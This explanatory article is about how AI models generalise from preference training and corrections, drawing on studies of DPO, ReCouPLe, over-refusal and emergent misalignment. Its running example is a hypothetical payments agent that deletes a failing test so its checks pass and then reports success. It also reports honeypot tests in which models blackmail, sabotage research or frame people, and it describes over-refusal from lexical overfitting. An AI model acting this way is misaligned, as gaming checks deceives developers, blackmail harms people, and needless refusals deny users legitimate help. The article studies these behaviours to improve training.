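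With 500 selected ties, the model chose correctly in 92.1% of the hotel tests, compared with 74.6% with 500 random ties. In the emoji tests, it chose correctly 68.4% of the time with selected ties and 59.3% with random ones. For hotels, 300 selected ties gave better results than 750 random ones.

The researchers could create reliable ties for these experiments because they knew which features were irrelevant. With real answers, someone has to judge whether two are equally good. *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, a post by the team that wrote the earlier paper, accepts that this sets a limit. If the labeller can judge only how good an answer looks after careful study, ties can reduce a model's reliance on hasty impressions, but they can't take it beyond the labeller's careful judgment.

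### Using a stated reason

A labeller who knows why one option is better can give the reason, just as a developer can explain what was wrong with an agent's trajectory. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) built ReCouPLe, a reward model that uses such reasons, in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*. In their main example, a simulated robot arm has to handle the larger of two cubes. In training, the larger cube is always the same colour within each task, so a reward model can predict every choice from colour alone.

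ReCouPLe represents each trajectory as a list of numbers, *φ*. A language model turns the reason, "the cube is larger", into another list of the same length, *ψ*. ReCouPLe then splits *φ* into a part that points in the direction of the reason and a remainder at right angles to it:

aligned part = (*φ* · *ψ* / |*ψ*|²) × *ψ*

remainder = *φ* − aligned part

A trajectory's score is the sum of the scores of its aligned part and the remainder. Training requires the aligned part's score to account for the labeller's choice by itself. In the stricter of two versions, training also penalises any difference between the scores of the two remainders. Suppose the preferred trajectory leads by 2 points, 1 from each part, much like the weights (1, 1) in the earlier example. Training then raises the aligned part's lead and reduces the remainder's lead to zero.

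This calculation doesn't force the model to associate "larger" with size. If the larger cube were red in every task, the model could use the direction for "larger" to represent redness and still fit the data perfectly. Hwang and colleagues' tasks help to prevent this because the larger cube is red when the robot must pick it up and blue when it must put it somewhere. "Larger" is the reason in both tasks, so no single colour can account for it.

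The researchers then swapped the colours. On the cube-picking task, a reward model trained on that task alone, without reasons, chose the right trajectory 54% of the time. Training on two tasks without reasons raised this to 60%, and ReCouPLe raised it to 82%. Adding the reason as an extra training signal, without separating the two parts, gave only 62%. When the models worked from images, those trained without reasons scored 17%, which means they usually followed the colour, while ReCouPLe scored 71%.

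With reasons for only a quarter of the pairs, ReCouPLe still chose correctly 78% of the time. This suggests that a few explanations can change what a model learns from many unexplained choices. With 2,000 comparisons per task instead of 1,000, ReCouPLe's accuracy rose to 91%, while the other methods barely improved.

The strict version treats every difference outside the stated reason as irrelevant, so it works less well when trajectories differ for several legitimate reasons. In another test, the reasons varied and the background colour was misleading. On one task, the strict version scored 71%, while a looser version that requires only that the stated reason matter more than the rest scored 79%. A program supplied the reasons, and all of them were accurate. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that real ones may be noisy or expensive to collect.

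### Can two answers be too similar?

The argument so far supports using pairs that differ in as few ways as possible. D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues make the same case in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024), where they describe irrelevant differences between answers as a credit assignment problem. They had GPT-4 Turbo revise an 8-billion-parameter model's answers while keeping most of the text, then trained the smaller model to prefer the revisions. For comparison, they paired the smaller model's answers with separate answers by GPT-4 Turbo, and with other answers by the smaller model.

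They trained the model on each set with direct preference optimization (DPO), described earlier, and with their own method, APO-zero. The table shows the largest change in the model's score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning, where it originally scored 41.5%:

| Preferred answer | DPO | APO-zero |
|---|---|---|
| Separate answer by GPT-4 Turbo | −5.0 points | −1.7 points |
| The better of the model's own two answers | +4.0 points | +4.7 points |
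| Revision by GPT-4 Turbo | +0.6 points | +7.7 points |

GPT-4 Turbo wrote the preferred answers in both the first and the last row, so the large difference between those rows supports the case for closely matched pairs. But DPO gained almost nothing from the revisions on this test. On a later version with different questions, DPO gained 5.1 points and APO-zero gained 6.0.

DPO has a known weakness that may explain the poor result. Its loss compares the two answers only with each other, so the loss can fall while both answers become less likely, as long as the rejected answer's probability shrinks by a larger proportion. If the chosen answer goes from 50% to 30% and the rejected one from 40% to 10%, the ratio between them rises from 1.25 to 3, but the chance that the model writes something else also rises, from 10% to 60%.

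Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement. It is harmless if the probability goes to answers that mean the same as the chosen one, but the probability may instead go to answers that mean the opposite. When they trained a 1-billion-parameter model to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 85% to as little as 1%, and "Yes" became more likely.

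To see how this can happen, suppose the model represents each word by two numbers, for how negative and how emphatic it is. "No" is (1, 0), "Never" is (1.5, 1) and "Yes" is (−1, 0). DPO moves the model in the direction of the chosen word minus the rejected one, which is (−0.5, −1), or "less negative and less emphatic". Each word's logit then changes in proportion to how well the word matches this direction:

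- "No": 1 × (−0.5) + 0 × (−1) = −0.5
- "Never": 1.5 × (−0.5) + 1 × (−1) = −1.75
- "Yes": −1 × (−0.5) + 0 × (−1) = +0.5

"No" has gained on "Never", as the training required, but "Yes" has gained on both. In effect, the model has treated being negative as part of what was wrong with "Never". A reward model that scored words by the same two numbers would make the same mistake. Adding a second pair, with "No" preferred to "Yes", corrects this mistake. The two directions add up to (1.5, −1), and the changes become +1.5 for "No", +1.25 for "Never" and −1.5 for "Yes".

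Razin and colleagues found the same problem when they tried to make an 8-billion-parameter model refuse more unsafe requests. They had it answer each request twice and used DPO to teach it to prefer refusals. In more than 70% of the pairs, both answers were refusals, so another model chose between them. After training, the refusal rate had fallen from 74.4% to 33.4%. A developer who trained the payments agent on pairs of honest reports, always choosing the more polite one, might likewise make it more likely to claim success.

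### Similar text or similar meaning

These results seem to contradict the case for near misses, and Razin and colleagues do recommend "sufficiently distinct" pairs. But the number of characters that differed between two answers did not predict displacement. What did predict it was a measure based on the model's internal representations. If *h*<sup>+</sup> and *h*<sup>−</sup> are the sums of these representations over the chosen and the rejected answer, the measure is:

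similarity score = *h*<sup>+</sup> · *h*<sup>−</sup> − |*h*<sup>+</sup>|²

The length-adjusted similarity score was usually higher for two refusals or two compliant answers than for one of each. Two refusals that share few words can still cause displacement, while a small edit that turns a refusal into compliance may not. But a model may also represent that edit as a minor change, so a developer would have to measure the similarity for that particular model.

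Training only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest adjusted scores prevented the fall in refusals. Adding a term to the loss that directly raises the probability of the chosen answer also prevented it, though the refusal rate rose less. Displacement isn't always harmful, and the researchers note that DPO has often improved models' general ability to follow instructions. It may do more damage in mathematics. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) points out that few answers in mathematics are correct, so any probability the chosen answer loses is likely to go to a wrong one.

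Filtering discards the close pairs that could have isolated a fault. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) argues that developers should keep difficult pairs and train on them differently. Its method, MixDPO, did better than earlier remedies for displacement. In this study, adding a term for the chosen answer, as Razin and colleagues tried, produced roughly half the scores of plain DPO on both measures.

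APO-zero also keeps the close pairs but removes DPO's freedom to lower both probabilities:

loss = −*σ*(*r*(chosen)) + *σ*(*r*(rejected))

Here *r* is *β* times the logarithm of how many times more likely the answer has become since training began. The first term raises the probability of the chosen answer and the second lowers that of the rejected one, regardless of the gap between them. Raising the chosen answer's probability makes sense only if that answer is better than what the model would normally write. When D'Oosterlinck and colleagues used chosen answers mostly from weaker models, a variant that lowers both probabilities worked better.

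A developer who has a corrected version of a faulty step can also train the model to imitate the correction and leave the original out of the loss. *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits* (2026) does this with small corrections at the point of failure. It describes DPO as an alternative that would also push the model away from the original mistake, but does not compare the two methods. Imitation avoids penalising text that the original and the correction share. In the payments example, the agent would learn to reopen the function at step 7, but the training would not directly discourage it from deleting the test.

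## How broadly should a marked fault be generalised?

Suppose the agent knows for certain that deleting the yen test at step 7 was the fault. It must still decide which other acts to avoid. At least four prohibitions are possible:

| Prohibition | Harmful act it allows | Harmless act it blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Never delete the yen test | Deleting the test for another currency | Deleting the yen test after the shop stops accepting yen |
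| Never delete any test | Telling the test program to skip the yen test | Deleting the test of a feature that the shop has dropped |
| Never delete a file that someone else created | Rewriting the yen test to expect the wrong price | Clearing out old log files |
| Never make a check pass by weakening it | Deleting a passing test that would catch a later bug | Loosening a test that fails over a negligible rounding difference |

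At step 7, the agent deleted the yen test, a test file that someone else had created, and the deletion made the remaining checks pass. This step breaks all four prohibitions, so the mark gives the agent no reason to prefer one over the others.

If the agent has written no tests of its own, the second and third prohibitions each forbid everything the one above forbids, and more. The ban on weakening checks is broader in that it covers acts that delete nothing, but it allows the agent to delete an obsolete test that passes.

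### As far as the explanation reaches

One way to choose is to work out why the act was harmful and avoid every act that would be harmful for the same reason. Mitchell, Keller and Kedar-Cabelli (1986), in *Explanation-Based Generalization*, described a general method for learning from a single example in this way. It needs four things:

- a definition of the concept to learn
- one example of it
- a domain theory, which is a set of rules and facts about the subject
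- an operationality criterion, which specifies the terms the learned rule may use, so that the learner can apply it easily

In one illustration, a program learns when it is safe to stack one object on another. By definition, stacking is safe if either the lower object is not fragile or the upper one is lighter. The example is a red box with a volume of 1 and a density of 0.1 on a blue end table.

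The program first proves that the example fits the definition. The box weighs 1 × 0.1 = 0.1, an end table weighs 5 by default, and 0.1 is less than 5, so the box is lighter. The proof doesn't use the colours, so they don't matter. The program then works backwards through the proof and replaces the particular values with general conditions:

*x* is safe to stack on *y* if *y* is an end table and volume(*x*) × density(*x*) < 5

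This rule also covers a green box with a volume of 10 and a density of 0.4. A method that only compares examples would need many of them and some assumption about which features could matter.

The same method can generalise a fault. Suppose the concept is "an act that hides a bug". The agent's domain theory includes three facts: a test that fails because of a bug reveals the bug, a test that doesn't run reveals nothing, and deleting a test stops it from running. The proof that step 7 hid a bug doesn't mention yen or who created the file, but it does require that the test was failing because of a real bug. The resulting rule forbids the agent from deleting any test that is failing because of a real bug, but allows it to delete one that is out of date.

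Whether the rule also covers skipping a test depends on the operationality criterion. If the agent must state its rule in terms of commands, the rule covers only deletion. If "stops a test from revealing a bug" is an acceptable term, the rule covers skipping and rewriting too. Similarly, the stacking rule doesn't cover heavy objects on sturdy surfaces, although the definition allows them, because the program generalises only from the reason that applied in its example.

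The method also depends on the domain theory. An agent that believes deleting other people's files is always harmful can prove just as easily step 7 was harmful, and would then learn never to delete a file that someone else created.

### Letting other cases decide

An agent without a reliable explanation can assign each prohibition a probability and revise it with Bayes' rule as more cases come in. Suppose it assumes that exactly one of the four is right and starts with the probabilities in the table below. The mark on step 7 doesn't change these probabilities, because all four prohibitions forbid that step.

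Later the agent deletes a passing test for gift cards, which the shop no longer sells, and the developer accepts this. Suppose the developer overlooks a forbidden act 10% of the time:

| What the developer forbids | Probability before | Chance of accepting the deletion | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting the yen test | 10% | 100% | 0.10 | 18% |
| Deleting any test | 30% | 10% | 0.03 | 5% |
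| Deleting other people's files | 20% | 10% | 0.02 | 4% |
| Weakening a check | 40% | 100% | 0.40 | 73% |

The products add up to 0.55, and dividing each product by 0.55 gives the last column. The ban on weakening checks is still four times as likely as the ban on deleting the yen test, because neither forbids deleting the gift-card test. An acceptable case is evidence only against prohibitions broad enough to forbid it. To rule out a prohibition that is too narrow, the agent needs another bad example, such as a rejected attempt in which it told the test program to skip a test.

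The agent should also consider how the examples came about. Suppose a project has 2,000 files, 50 of them tests, and the developer illustrates a rule with three forbidden deletions, all of tests. If the rule covered every file and the developer had picked examples at random, the chance of getting three tests would be (50/2,000)<sup>3</sup>, or 1 in 64,000, so the agent can conclude that the rule is about tests. But if the developer was only labelling what the agent had done, all three examples may involve tests simply because this agent often deletes them.

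Courts have a similar problem when one decision binds later cases. The legal scholar Arthur Goodhart argued in 1930 that the principle of a case consists of the decision and the facts that the judge treated as material. Lücke (1989), in *Ratio Decidendi*, discusses Goodhart's example of a woman who died of shock after seeing a car accident that endangered her child. Her husband won damages from the person who had carelessly caused it. If the judge treated her being the child's mother as immaterial, the decision would also cover a bystander. Critics pointed out that even a material fact can be described more or less generally. A snail in a bottle of ginger beer can also be described as a harmful thing to consume or, more generally, as a thing capable of causing harm. Lücke answers that a decision binds later courts only in cases at least as strong as the original, so a ruling in favour of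 a bystander would cover a mother, but not the reverse. By this standard, an objection to deleting one failing test would cover deleting ten, but might not cover skipping one.

### When a refusal attaches to a word

Language models that learn to refuse harmful requests sometimes attach the prohibition to the wrong feature. *XSTest* (2023) found that several leading models of the time refused many safe requests that resembled unsafe ones. It attributed this to "lexical overfitting", an excessive sensitivity to certain words. The models should have learned to refuse requests for help killing someone, but had partly learned to refuse requests containing words like "kill". Reward models that prefer long answers have similarly learned the wrong feature.

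Newer models still react to single words. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, took harmless requests that eight models had refused and replaced one word in each with a synonym. The refusal rate fell by 3 to 28 percentage points, depending on the model. Replacing a word they expected to be unimportant changed the rate by at most 2 points.

They also added sexual or violent words to the end of 20 harmless requests, which raised one model's refusal rate by 37 points more than adding neutral words did. This is weaker evidence of a mistake, because in nearly all of its refusals the model treated the added word as part of the request, so it may have interpreted the user as asking for something different.

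The wording of the training examples is partly to blame. A typical example pairs a harmful request with a stock refusal, such as "I'm unable to assist with that request", followed by a reason. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, trained models on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 harmful requests, and varied which parts of the refusal the model saw. These are the results for one 8-billion-parameter model:

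| Responses to harmful requests in training | Safe requests answered (XSTest) | Harmful requests answered (MaliciousInstruct) |
|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal and reason | 39% | 2% |
| Stock refusal only | 48% | 2% |
| Reason only | 71% | 6% |
| Reason only, in general terms | 66% | 2% |
| Reason only, naming the forbidden act | 80% | 5% |

A general reason might begin "Engaging in this kind of behavior is illegal", while one that names the act might begin "Counterfeiting money is illegal". Naming the act helped the model tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Leaving out the stock refusal reduced safety only slightly in these tests, and the model resisted attempts to trick it into answering harmful requests about as well as before.

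Kim and Kim suggest that when so many responses begin the same way, a model can learn to link that beginning to surface words in the request. To test this, they added the stock refusal only to responses whose requests contained one chosen word. With "kill" as the chosen word, the model answered 76% of harmless requests containing it, compared with 82% for a model trained only on reasons. With "shoot", the figures were 72% and 88%.

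Each word had only 50 test requests, so the difference for "kill" is three requests. But all five words showed a drop, and requests containing the other words were mostly unaffected, except that the model answered fewer requests containing "money" whichever word was chosen.

Much of the problem seems to come from repeating the same opening, even one that isn't a refusal. Starting every reason with "Thank you for asking!" reduced the share of safe requests answered from 71% to 44%. Using 15 different refusals instead of one raised that share from 39% to 55%.

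A model can also learn to refuse because of parts of a request that don't sound dangerous. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, give the example of a user who asks for help creating a fake testimonial video. A model that learns to refuse this may become more likely to refuse other requests that begin "Can you help me" or involve creating a video.

In a test of the effect, GPT-4o rewrote harmful training requests to make them harmless while changing as little as possible. For example, a request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about retrieving documents from it "legally and securely". An 8-billion-parameter model refused 4% of the rewritten requests before safety training and 71% afterwards, although the training had also included ordinary requests with helpful answers. When the rewritten requests resembled the originals less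 closely, it refused 45%.

The remedy was to add the rewritten requests, paired with helpful answers, to the training data. 248 of these worked better than about 22,000 ordinary requests. The model refused 5% of harmless database tasks, where words like "drop" and "execute" are routine, instead of 99%. On a set of especially hard harmless requests, it refused 59% instead of nearly 100%. But the model was also somewhat less safe. On one test, it complied with 8.0% of harmful requests, compared with 1.4% when trained with ordinary requests and 86% before safety training.

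These rewritten requests are similar to Winston's near misses. When the rewrites were less close to the original requests, the refusal rate on general chat requests rose from 21% to 55%, while compliance with harmful requests fell from 8.0% to 3.5%. For the payments agent, the equivalent would be to pair the example of deleting the yen test with one where deleting an outdated test was accepted in otherwise similar circumstances.

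### When narrow training spreads

Training on a narrow task can also affect behaviour far outside it. In 2025, researchers discovered by accident that a model trained to write insecure code could behave badly in unrelated conversations. This effect is called emergent misalignment. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), it occurs across model families, sizes and training methods, including methods that change only a tiny part of the model.

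In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that, after narrow training, some test questions brought out much more bad behaviour than others. The model's activations before that training partly predicted which questions would do so. This suggests that how far a lesson spreads depends on what the model already represents as similar, much as a prior affects which prohibition an agent chooses.

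Researchers still disagree about why narrow training can cause broad misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) describes several explanations, including that narrow training may strengthen internal features linked to a "misaligned persona". It also describes a study arguing that broad misalignment is easier to induce than misalignment confined to one task. The paper favours an explanation based on how the original model represents the training data, rather than on comparisons between models and people.

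The size of the effect is also uncertain. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* cites evidence that the measured rate for the same answers changes substantially with the judge or threshold used, and that the usual measure doesn't separate misalignment from a general loss of ability.

These models learned to produce bad behaviour, whereas the payments agent is supposed to learn to avoid it. The results show that a model can generalise very broadly from narrow examples, but they don't show that penalising an agent for deleting one test would make it more honest in general. The penalty might only make the agent more likely to skip the test instead of deleting it.

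### Lessons that agents write for themselves

When an agent writes down what it learned from a failure, a developer can read how broad the lesson is. *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested a memory of such lessons. After each task, a language model judges whether the agent succeeded, without seeing the correct answer. The system then condenses the agent's experience into a few short, general lessons. Before a new task, it finds the most similar earlier tasks and adds their lessons to the agent's instructions.

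The researchers compared this with two more specific kinds of memory, complete records of past attempts and "workflows", which are routines extracted from successful ones. The table shows the success rate on WebArena, a set of tasks on simulated websites:

| What the agent can read | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from earlier tasks | 40.5% | 46.7% | 41.7% |
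| Complete records | 42.1% | 47.7% | 42.6% |
| Workflows | 44.1% | 47.6% | 40.8% |
| General lessons | 48.8% | 53.9% | 46.3% |

General lessons worked best with all three models. But the lessons also drew on failures, which the workflows did not, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the gain came from generality.

A stored lesson can be general and still have a narrow effect. Suppose the payments agent writes, "Never make a check pass by weakening it." The program selects lessons by comparing tasks, so it may not show this one when the agent is repairing a login page, even if the agent is about to delete a failing test. If the judge mistakes a failure for a success, the agent may also store what it did wrong as a useful strategy.

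### Examples with and without reasons

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compares training on good behaviour alone with training that also includes reasons. It uses "honeypots", fictional situations in which a model can pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did so 22% of the time on average.

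They first trained it on about 10,000 similar situations in which the model never took the opportunity. This lowered the rate only to 15%. They then produced new responses under extra instructions, such as to be transparent and respect established rules, and removed those instructions before training. The model still did the right thing in every example, but it explained its ethical reasoning more often than in the first set. Training on these responses lowered the rate to about 3%. The results were similar when every data set had 8,000 examples.

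This supports giving reasons, though the extra instructions may also have changed the responses in other ways. The reasons are explanations in the model's visible answers, not its private reasoning.

Training on honeypots also risks teaching too narrow a prohibition. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on such situations. The model's blackmail rate was close to zero, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from the training examples. A test that resembles the training data would not reveal this.

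Kutasov and colleagues therefore tried examples that looked very different from the test. In each, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice. Training on 3 million tokens of this advice worked as well on the honeypots as 85 million tokens of honeypot examples with reasons. It also gave the best overall result on a broader test of misaligned behaviour.

The subject matter alone was not enough, since the misalignment rate was 19% without the last stage of preparing the advice. In that stage, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's description of its intended values. The rewriting could change both the advice and the reasons for it, so the experiment does not separate their effects.

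All of this training used examples of good behaviour. For the payments agent, an equivalent example would show it keeping the failing test and explaining that deleting the test would hide the bug. Self-distillation from critiques starts from the agent's own mistakes instead, but studies of this method mainly measured success rates, not how broadly the lesson generalised.

A model can also learn to follow a prohibition only in the kind of setting where it was taught. Most of Claude 4's safety training consisted of conversations without tools, and Kutasov and colleagues concluded that this training had not prepared the model for work as an agent. In another experiment, they kept the users' requests the same but added descriptions of tools and more varied background instructions. The model never needed the tools, yet its behaviour on the honeypots improved somewhat faster during training. The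 variety may have made it harder for the model to learn a rule that applied only in ordinary chats.
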